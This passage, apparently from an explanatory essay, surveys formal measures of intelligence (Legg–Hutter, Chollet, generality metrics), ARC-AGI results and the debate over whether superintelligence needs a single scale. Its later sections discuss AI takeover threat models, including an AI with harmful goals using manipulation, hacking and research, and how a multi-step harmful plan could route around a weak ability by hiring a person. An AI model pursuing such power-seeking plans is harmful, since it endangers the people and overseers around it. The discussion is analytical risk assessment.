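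Legg and Hutter argued for a ranking of some agents without exact scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue should score very low, because chess is a single environment with a tiny weight. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward should score higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all environments that fit its experience, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI is not computable either. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would rank, and suggested that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for human senses.

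### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the measure needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a different machine changes the weights of the environments.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the formula for Υ, although the usual reply is that it hardly matters, because any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program. If that program is 100 bits long, changing machines adds at most 100 bits to the complexity of anything, which is negligible for a string whose complexity is a million bits. But in Υ the complexity is an exponent, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

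Changing each environment's complexity by two bits can be enough to reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, agent A scored 0.9 and 0.3, and agent B scored 0.4 and 0.7. If these are their rewards in two environments with complexities of 2 and 4 bits, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and A leads by 0.244 to 0.144. On a machine that swaps the two complexities, B leads by 0.200 to 0.131.

Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could change the order of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect can be as large as possible. One of their proofs goes like this:

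1. Look at the first action that AIXI takes. Describe an environment in which this action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum.
2. Give this environment a weight of 0.999, and shrink all the original weights to a thousandth of their size. Every environment still has a positive weight, as the theory requires.
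3. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Another construction works for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing. The environment acts normally while the agent follows the prescribed behaviour, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the prescribed behaviour is doing nothing, putting enough weight on this environment brings the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum. If AIXI's designer builds such weights into it, AIXI will follow almost any foolish policy, because it calculates that departing from the policy would probably end all reward. It can then score arbitrarily close to the minimum under the original weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

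Rigged machines can have short translations to and from a standard machine, so requiring such translations would not reliably exclude them. In the second construction, AIXI departs from the prescribed behaviour only if it expects a reward below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of the prescribed behaviour, which is short if the behaviour is to do nothing. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines from the lengths of the translations between them, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

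Leike and Hutter's theorems show that the mathematics does not determine which machines are sensible, so someone has to choose the weights, just as someone has to decide how much each test counts. The theorems do not show that two sensible machines would produce different rankings of a person and a chess computer, and Leike and Hutter call their rigged machines unnatural.

Using a partial order does not avoid the choice either. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. This is because whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action forever and punishes the second's.

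### No free lunch

Some critics go further and argue that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that anyone can check by counting. Suppose a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each of ten objects, and a learner has seen the answers for seven. Eight rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the other three answers. For any unseen object, four of these rules give yes and four give no. If all rules are equally likely, no method can predict the unseen answers better than a coin toss.

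*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence fail if they claim true generality, because no single algorithm is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered an earlier version of this objection by pointing out that, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, universal intelligence does not give every problem equal weight.

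The reply is good because nearly all the problems in an equally weighted average are noise. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules that assign yes or no to a thousand objects, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 900 bits, so less than one rule in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description that short. An agent that did well on the few rules with regular patterns and badly on all the others would be average by the theorem's standard, but it could be extremely useful in a world that has regular patterns.

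*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states a weaker conclusion that does follow: no notion of general learning is independent of a distribution of tasks. Such a distribution assigns a weight to each task, so this agrees with Leike and Hutter's finding. General intelligence is possible, but how general an agent is depends on which tasks count and how much.

### Learning with little knowledge and practice

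François Chollet, an AI researcher, accepted this dependence and built it into his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that human intelligence is broad but far from universal. For example, people can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when researchers ask them for the longest route. Chollet therefore rejected Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and proposed measuring intelligence only on tasks that matter to people.

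Chollet also separated intelligence from skill. A developer can produce skill at almost any task by programming the solution in advance or supplying unlimited training data. The program OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play, but within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. In his view, a more intelligent system reaches the same skill with less prior knowledge and practice.

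Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, a task's contribution to a system's intelligence is

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's score is the average over all the tasks in question. Chollet defines the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information it receives in training, as long as that information is still new to it. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the original system nor the simplest program for the training examples supplies.

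For example, suppose two systems reach full skill on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. A fast learner with experience of 0.3 scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. A slow learner needs to receive the same information several times before absorbing it, so its experience might be 1.1, and it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A system that contains the whole solution from the start scores zero on the task, because it has nothing left to generalise.

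Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, and it also depends on a reference machine. Its other weights can be chosen freely, since Chollet describes the value of one set of tasks over another as entirely subjective. He recommends comparing systems only if they can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. Such a comparison is more limited than a ranking of all minds but much easier to justify.

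### The ARC-AGI tests in 2026

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to put this idea into practice. Each puzzle in the first test, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people probably have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that small numbers of things can be counted. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third test, the best program in the first competition, held in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type, and the winner of its 2025 competition solved 24%.

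AI systems have now largely solved both tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. These two figures are not on the same scale, because a model's score depends on how many moves it takes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is found by dividing the human number of moves by the model's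 and squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026 the model had reached 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard software for connecting a model to them. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. Both let the model keep notes between moves, but OpenAI's software also preserves its reasoning. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later scored 100% with a similarly adapted setup. Measuring an agent's intelligence with a single number therefore requires deciding what counts as part of the agent, because the model alone and the model with its software are different agents.

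ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that, with OpenAI's software, Astra completed 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person who solved them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, still does not regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games are a limited, closed setting.

The tests also leave out the part of Chollet's formula that accounts for what a model knew beforehand and how much it practised on similar puzzles. The puzzles are meant to be new enough to keep both small. The foundation believes that this failed with the first two tests, because developers can train a model on millions of automatically generated puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for the colours although nobody had given it the codes or told it which test it was taking. There is similar evidence about the third test,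 ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, nearly four times the previous record, but only tied with two other models on a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This supports the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. But the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from below 1% in six months is still a large gain in the ability to explore unfamiliar games.

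### Capability and generality as two numbers

The measures of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet combine how much an agent can do with how evenly it can do it. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed reporting these separately. They place tasks on a scale of difficulty and plot the share the agent solves at each level. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is high if the agent solves nearly everything up to some level and nearly nothing beyond it.

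In symbols, let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Capability is Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*, and *M* = ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* is larger when the agent's successes are on harder tasks. The spread is √(2*M* − Ψ²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread. Three imaginary agents on a scale from 0 to 10 show how this works:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
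| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three solve half of the tasks, but only the first is general. The third resembles a specialist program that solves hard problems of one kind and fails at trivial ones of another. The measure can detect this without anyone sorting the tasks by subject, as long as the specialist fails some easy tasks.

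Generality in this sense is quite different from *g*. A strong *g* factor describes a group rather than how general any one person is, and the group can still include a few extreme specialists. A person's score on *g* is closer to capability, since it indicates how well they do compared with others. Someone who solves every easy task and no hard ones has a low score on *g* but is perfectly general. Adding a thousand copies of a specialist program to a sample could completely change its first principal component, but it would not affect anyone's capability or generality, as long as difficulty is based on the tasks themselves and not on how often others solve them.

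Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 496 people on 23 mazes and found that no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so by the usual standard there was no general factor. Yet some people were very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to their own limit of difficulty. About 13% of the people did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. The researchers also compared 48 people with 12 programs on letter series such as a, d, g, j. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they could solve some difficult series with regular steps but missed easy ones with a different pattern.

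The result now depends on the choice of difficulty scale, as it previously depended on the choice of weights. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts a program's running time. Other tasks allow several reasonable scales. For example, the researchers compared 419 programs that identify iris species from flower measurements. A neural network was the most capable when a flower's difficulty was the share of similar flowers that belong to another species, but a simpler statistical method came first when difficulty was the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Stretching one part of the scale also increases the measured capability of agents that succeed there, so capability has meaningful units only if difficulty does.

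One agent may also be more capable while another is more general, so the two numbers can rank them in opposite orders. If both agents are perfectly general, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves, so they can be ranked without deciding how much each task counts. Real agents are not perfectly general. The people who did the mazes averaged 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect generality.

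## The dispute over whether superintelligence needs a single scale, 2014 to 2026

If no real agent is perfectly general, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to become more intelligent than people. Much writing about the dangers of AI assumes that this could happen. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described machines that start far below a human baseline, draw level with it, reach the combined ability of all humanity and then rise far above that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model, because it places all minds, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. (A machine may still move along the line at an accelerating pace.)

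Bostrom also defined superintelligence in a way that doesn't need such a line, as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. One could check this one domain at a time. Critics have mostly attacked the line, and defenders have mostly answered with something closer to this definition.

### Growth equations and their units

Soon after Bostrom's book appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity that can grow almost without limit, and even writes differential equations for it. In these equations, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Davis expected Bostrom to defend the equations as a simplification, but he thought the prediction of a quick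 rise from human to superhuman intelligence depended on them and became much weaker without them.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose a machine's intelligence *I* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *I*² per year. Then *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which passes every finite limit before the first year is over. The same machine can also be measured by *J* = 1 − 1/*I*, which ranks any set of machines in the same order as *I*. But *J* = *t*, which rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate. Whether the growth is explosive therefore depends on the choice of scale, which a ranking of minds does not determine.

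The same difficulty affects a comparison that Bostrom took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky held that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a man. Bostrom concluded that AI would take much longer to get from mouse to ordinary person than from ordinary person to Einstein. Davis accepted the comparison but not the conclusion, because researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking that everybody does. Timing how long AI takes to pass through the human range on a particular task avoids the need to compare gaps. On the ARC-AGI-3 games this took about six months, which is very fast, but they are only one kind of task.

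The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). MIRI pointed out that Bostrom had called the single dimension inessential and had offered his equations only as illustrations. One could replace the single dimension with a profile of many abilities. MIRI preferred a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that does not mention intelligence at all. In this version, people may build systems that program better than people do. Those systems could then build still better programmers, and if programming ability correlates with various kinds of reasoning, those abilities will grow too.

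This version leaves two questions that a single scale obscured: whether gains in programming speed accelerate or stall, and whether other abilities keep pace. Suppose a system needs 12 months to produce a successor that programs twice as fast, and each further doubling takes the same amount of work. The second doubling then takes six months and the third takes three, and any number of doublings would fit within 24 months of the start. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the same steps take 12, 18 and 27 months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the previous one, and slows down if it takes more. The calculation requires no measure of general intelligence, only programming speed, which has units because anyone can time a job.

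Davis and MIRI disagreed most directly about speed. Davis wrote that running a machine faster only saves time, since a slower one can eventually do the same things. MIRI answered that saving time is exactly the advantage to worry about. An artificial scientist that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. The arithmetic is correct, and the argument doesn't require a scale of intelligence. But MIRI conceded that some discoveries have to wait for equipment such as a particle accelerator. If a tenth of a project's time is spent on experiments that can't be sped up, thinking a million times faster makes the project only about ten times faster.

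Davis separately objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but no corresponding power over them. MIRI replied that a machine's speed advantage over people could be much greater than any difference between animals. Better measurements of intelligence could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what intelligence can accomplish.

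### Kelly's ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made the objection popular in 2017 with *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. Many technical people, he wrote, picture intelligence as being like loudness, with a genius louder than a small animal and a future AI louder still. Kelly compared this to the outdated idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has an equally long history of successful reproduction, and biologists draw the tree of life as a disc with all of them on the rim. He also doubted that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person or animal. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless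 concept.

The New Atlantis welcomed the essay and linked it to Gould's attack on reification. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first published in 2020, made the philosophical version of the complaint. It said that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional and that intelligent agents are totally ordered, though neither discusses intelligence at any length. A 2026 revision of the entry omits this criticism.

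The charge fits Kurzweil fairly well. When Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that it improves by levels, each taking exponentially more computation than the last. Those levels form a ranking, with people on one of them. The charge also fits Bostrom's picture of machines rising in intelligence, but not his definition of superintelligence, which requires only that a machine be better than people in nearly every domain. Two machines could both meet that requirement without anyone being able to say which was more intelligent.

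Kelly also reports that AI systems are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. This is in tension with his view that intelligence has no single measure, because without one nobody can say whether it has doubled. He could have made the weaker claim that no one had shown exponential growth in intelligence, only in the resources that go into AI.

Kelly's engineering argument is more substantial. He wrote that no design can be the best at everything, so a general mind will always lose to specialised ones. This holds for designs with the same resources, but a system with more resources could still beat a smaller one at everything. The specialists that a general AI would have to beat are people, whose brains run on about 20 watts. It would not matter much if a chess program could still beat the general system at chess. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the argument rules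 out a mind that is best at every task, but an AI could be dangerous without meeting that standard.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), disputes the inference that superintelligence is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's writer because they are better at each skill. Their lead, like GPT-5's over GPT-4, does not depend on how the skills are weighted. CITP expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

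This answers Kelly's claim as he stated it. It is less useful for comparing real machines with people, because the more dimensions one counts, the harder it is to be superior in all of them. A commenter on the post similarly argued that intelligence, unlike playing centre field, has no agreed list of component skills. If the list includes remembering where acorns are, people are not more intelligent than squirrels by this standard.

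### Machines larger than people

The best-known answer to Kelly's kind of argument is *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody that gives seven arguments against the possibility of a machine larger than a human being. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it might refer to height, weight or volume, people differ on all of these, and there are infinitely many other ways to measure size. On this argument, any future machine will be larger than people in some respects and smaller in others, just as machines are today. Cranes and aeroplanes are obviously larger than people, so the argument must be flawed. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to dismiss the objection that intelligence has many dimensions as a quibble.

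Size is a good comparison for intelligence, up to a point. It has several dimensions, so some pairs have no clear order. A giraffe, for example, is taller than a hippopotamus but weighs less. Even so, an elephant is clearly larger than a person. Size also shows the problem with saying "twice as large". If a person grew to twice their height without changing shape, they would have four times as much skin and eight times the weight. Height, skin area and weight all have good units, but there is no single answer to how many times larger the person has become.

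The comparison with size fails on the point most important to the fear of superintelligence, which is whether different abilities go together. Different measures of size go together because of geometry and the properties of materials, so a machine that weighs forty tonnes will not fit in a suitcase. No similar law connects skill at chess with skill at persuasion. A hundred metres of fishing line is longer than any person but weighs only a few grams. Such an uneven profile is unusual for a physical object, but it was normal for computer programs for decades. The parody therefore refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but gives no reason to think that a machine that surpasses people in one ability will surpass them in others.

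AGI Friday proposes calling a system an artificial general intelligence once nobody can find a way in which it is less capable than people. Adult humans do not beat chimpanzees at everything, as the same post acknowledges. According to the post, the difference that matters is that people can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon, while chimpanzees survive because people let them. This second standard is much better for judging danger, because under the first, a system that ran the whole economy would not qualify if it had one harmless weakness. A commenter on the post predicted that even very capable systems will keep doing some things badly and will learn to avoid them, as people learn to turn on the light when they enter a dark room. The commenter thought this would make a catastrophe look stranger than most people imagine, but would not prevent one.

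### Strength, football and computation

Whether the abilities of machines rise together is a question of fact. The essayist Scott Alexander argued that they do in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He was answering the charge that anyone who worries about an intelligence explosion must believe in intelligence as a perfect essence, like one of Plato's ideal forms. Alexander replied that intelligence exists in the ordinary, fuzzy way that strength does. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things, but there may be no answer to whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. The word "strength" is useful only because the different kinds of strength correlate.

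Alexander compares the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, with the correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. The first is 0.72 and the second is 0.76. If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen students will rank in the same order on both parts of the test about 76% of the time. For grip strength in the two hands, the figure is 77%. The order agrees more often when the gap between two people is larger, which is why Tyson and the grandmother are easy to compare. A student who leads another by one standard deviation on the verbal part also leads in mathematics in 77% of cases, while one who leads by four standard deviations does so in 99.8%.

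Alexander's other example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who scored 135 on an IQ test. The score may seem surprisingly low or surprisingly high, and both reactions are compatible with a moderate correlation between IQ and chess ability. If Kasparov was the best chess player among a hundred million people, he was about 5.6 standard deviations above average at chess. His IQ was 2.3 standard deviations above average, as one would expect if the two correlated at about 0.4.

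Alexander extends the argument to animals and AI. Humans outdo chimpanzees at most intellectual tasks, chimpanzees outdo cows, and cows outdo frogs, roughly in line with their numbers of neurons. OpenAI's GPT-4 beats GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT. The "bitter lesson" in his title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that adding computation and training data has worked better than building expert knowledge into AI systems by hand. Alexander argues that if bigger networks with more data get better at nearly everything, it makes sense to talk about intelligence in AI.

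That is enough to make an intelligence explosion a coherent idea, but not a likely one. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only someone already strong can open it and become stronger still. He adds that something similar has already happened to humanity, when people became clever enough to invent writing and later to give iodine to people whose diets lacked it, which raised their IQs by a few points.

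The evidence from species and from generations of AI models is weaker than it looks. Frogs and people differ so much that almost any two measures of thinking will correlate across them, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a group of five-year-olds and adults. Similarly, comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 shows that a much larger model is better at most things, but it provides little evidence about how the abilities of two leading models, or of a leading model and a person, are related.

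A critic replied to Alexander in 2023 with a "football quotient", which adds up a player's skill at dribbling, shooting and so on. Such a number would be imperfect but useful, and might even be informative about basketball players. If the test had a written part on the rules and a physical part, scores on the two would probably correlate among American adults, because people who play the game learn its rules. GPT-4 might come in the top 1% on the written part and would score zero on the physical part, while a trained monkey might do the opposite. The critic argued that *g* exists in people because they all have much the same architecture, since nearly everyone can see, remember, speak and pursue simple goals. AI systems need not share an architecture. GPT-4 could pass a bar examination but had no lasting memory, so it could not represent a client from one meeting to the next. The critic thought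 it was a bad question to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

The examples are good, but a shared architecture cannot explain correlations by itself. If everyone had the same mental parts and the quality of each part varied independently, people with good memories would be no better than others at seeing shapes. Something still has to link the parts, whether a common cause, shared processes or parts that strengthen one another. A shared architecture does explain why every person can at least take every test, so nobody scores zero for being unable to take one, as GPT-4 does for football.

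A commenter on the reply suggested that the missing cause could be the design of neurons, which are of the same kind throughout one person's brain but differ in detail from person to person. In AI, the commenter suggested, the amount of computation used in training might play the role of *g*, because increasing it improves a model at almost everything. The commenter expected models that could also handle images to overcome many of the weaknesses the critic had listed. Language models have since learned to work with images and software tools, but GPT-5 still scored zero on long-term memory storage in 2025.

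If computation does play this part, it is a cause of ability, as schooling is, not an ability inside the model. It would also produce a common factor only among systems that turn computation into skill in similar ways. Giving a chess program ten times more computation improves only its chess. Researchers have since measured how strongly the scores of language models correlate, but their samples include few systems as different as a chess program or a self-driving car.

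Economic incentives may also keep a system's abilities at similar levels. Someone building a car on a fixed budget will not combine a superb engine with a broken gearbox, because spending the money on the weakest part improves the car more. AI developers have the same reason to improve whatever their systems do worst, provided that customers want it. This would even out the abilities that companies can sell, but not necessarily those that have no buyers or that developers try to suppress.

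The same commenter thought that replacing the single number with a bundle of abilities made the intelligence explosion argument only slightly weaker. How much weaker depends on how far a lack of progress in one ability holds back the others. If intelligence is a single number, a system clever enough to improve itself improves in every way by definition, whereas a system with a bundle of abilities may become a brilliant programmer but remain poor at choosing which experiments to run, and its slowest ability then limits the rest.

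### Strange minds and what they imply for risk

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most worried about superintelligence, had explicitly given up the single scale. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* They name Davis as a critic who makes this point, and agree with him that greater intelligence does not always bring greater power and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason why those limits should lie near the human level. They argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees that they have been to the Moon.

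This is a sound argument that a decisive advantage is possible without a scale, but it is not evidence that AI will have such an advantage. Humans and chimpanzees are only one case, and the human advantage took a very long time to appear. People with brains much like ours lived for most of their history without writing or cities.

That concession complicates a diagnosis by Oldenburg and colleagues, who divide researchers into realists and pluralists. Realists think that intelligence is one universal capacity by which systems can be ranked, while pluralists think that it consists of many capacities with no common measure. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has walked, which works very well on a featureless plain but would be disastrous in a forest. A realist considers the ant's method an approximate solution to the general problem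 of planning a route. A pluralist denies that the ant and a person navigating by landmarks are solving the same problem.

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, when larger language models improve at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better results on particular benchmarks. Pluralists like to quote the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of such progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. Realists therefore tend to fear superintelligence and to favour rules based on how capable a system is. Pluralists worry about specific harms, such as biased decisions in criminal courts, and prefer rules for specific uses.

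People who believe intelligence is a single capacity may well be more likely to fear superintelligence, but neither view implies the other. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence is a scalar and fear superintelligence more than almost anyone. A realist could equally believe that intelligence is a single capacity and that machines will stay low on the scale. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for mixed positions, such as believing in a universal process while testing each ability separately. They also acknowledge a problem with thorough pluralism: if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest asking instead how dangerous a system is to other agents, which can have an answer even when two minds work in completely different ways. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 under the same rules, although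 it did not think like him.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the most careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that anyone can weight all possible goals and environments non-arbitrarily. If one model gives a system a score of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will always give a very different score. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain.

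They infer that testers should be careful about generalizing from either an AI system's mistakes or its high scores. A strange mistake shows that a system has a blind spot, but does not settle what else it can do. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in ways that no person would notice and make a program misidentify the object. Some critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI has the other abilities that go with such a score in people.

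Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker for people. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in describing the correlations between human intellectual skills as poor, but the Minnesota twin study found only positive correlations between tests, and people are the best example of minds that one number describes fairly well. The argument is stronger for AI systems, animals and comparisons between the two, where the positive manifold has not been established. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, so the loss has to be measured for each kind of mind.

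Their conclusion does not mean that AI is safer. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may not notice when it becomes dangerous. A system could surpass everyone at research or at finding flaws in software while still failing at things a child can do.

### What each claim requires

The arguments about superintelligence use several kinds of comparison, and these need different things:

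| Claim about an AI system | What the claim requires |
| --- | --- |
| It is better than people at hacking, persuasion and research | An order on each of these abilities |
| It is more intelligent than people overall | Superiority in every ability, or agreed weights |
| It is twice as intelligent as a person | Equal units and a true zero |
| It will improve itself faster and faster | Units for the ability that improves itself, such as programming speed |
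| It does well on tests, so it will also be good at persuasion | Stable correlations among systems of its kind |

The main argument for danger requires only the first row. Bostrom lists abilities that would give an AI power, such as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system that was far better than any person or organisation at all of these would be dangerous if it had harmful goals, whatever it scored on other tasks and even if nobody could combine the scores. Davis and Kelly can still deny that such a system is likely, or that it would be as powerful as Bostrom thinks, but they need more support for this than the fact that intelligence has many dimensions.

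How dangerous a system is can depend on how uneven its abilities are. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. The plan works about 35% of the time. If the system's chance at one step is only 10%, the plan works about 4% of the time, but the average of the ten chances drops only from 90% to 82%, so an overall score would hardly change. The weakness would not protect anyone, however, if the system could hire a person for that step or find a plan that avoided it. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing which abilities a plan needs and which of those the system can do without.

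The claim that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another is the hardest to defend, because it requires a scale with equal units and a zero point that means no intelligence at all. Yet risk arguments rarely depend on it. The forecast that AI will speed up its own development can be stated in months of research time, and the claim that a machine thinks a million times faster than a person can be stated in seconds. Only people who claim that intelligence itself will explode, or that the human range is a narrow band on a much longer scale, have to say what the units of intelligence are.

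Predictions from test scores are the most common of these claims and the easiest to overlook. No one can test a system on everything, so developers and regulators have to infer some abilities from others. Suppose that, across many models, scores on a set of benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with skill at persuasion, and a new model scores two standard deviations above the average on the benchmarks. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model's expected skill at persuasion is 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Even with such a strong correlation, the 95% range runs from about 0.4, which is slightly above average, to 2.8, which is exceptional.

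That range also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones. A different architecture, a new training method, or the removal of one subject from the training data could change the correlation. A correlation measured in people is an even worse guide, because a machine can learn to solve IQ test puzzles without acquiring whatever else helps people solve them. Bostrom, whom critics often accuse of believing in a single scale, made this point himself. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he imagines learning that some future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He writes that we would have no idea what it could do, or even whether it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult.

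## Finding one general factor in the scores of language models, 2023 to 2025

Test scores can predict an AI system's other abilities only if those abilities correlate with the tested ones across similar systems. Researchers began to measure these correlations for language models in 2023, when there were enough models to compare. They build a table like the one Spearman built at the preparatory school, but with a row for each model instead of each boy and a column for each benchmark instead of each school subject. Then they apply factor analysis or PCA.

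Models are odd substitutes for people because a developer can retrain an existing model slightly and publish it under a new name, so two rows of the table may be almost the same case. The rows are also not a random sample of possible AI systems, because they include only models that companies and hobbyists chose to build and someone chose to test.

### Three factors in 29 models

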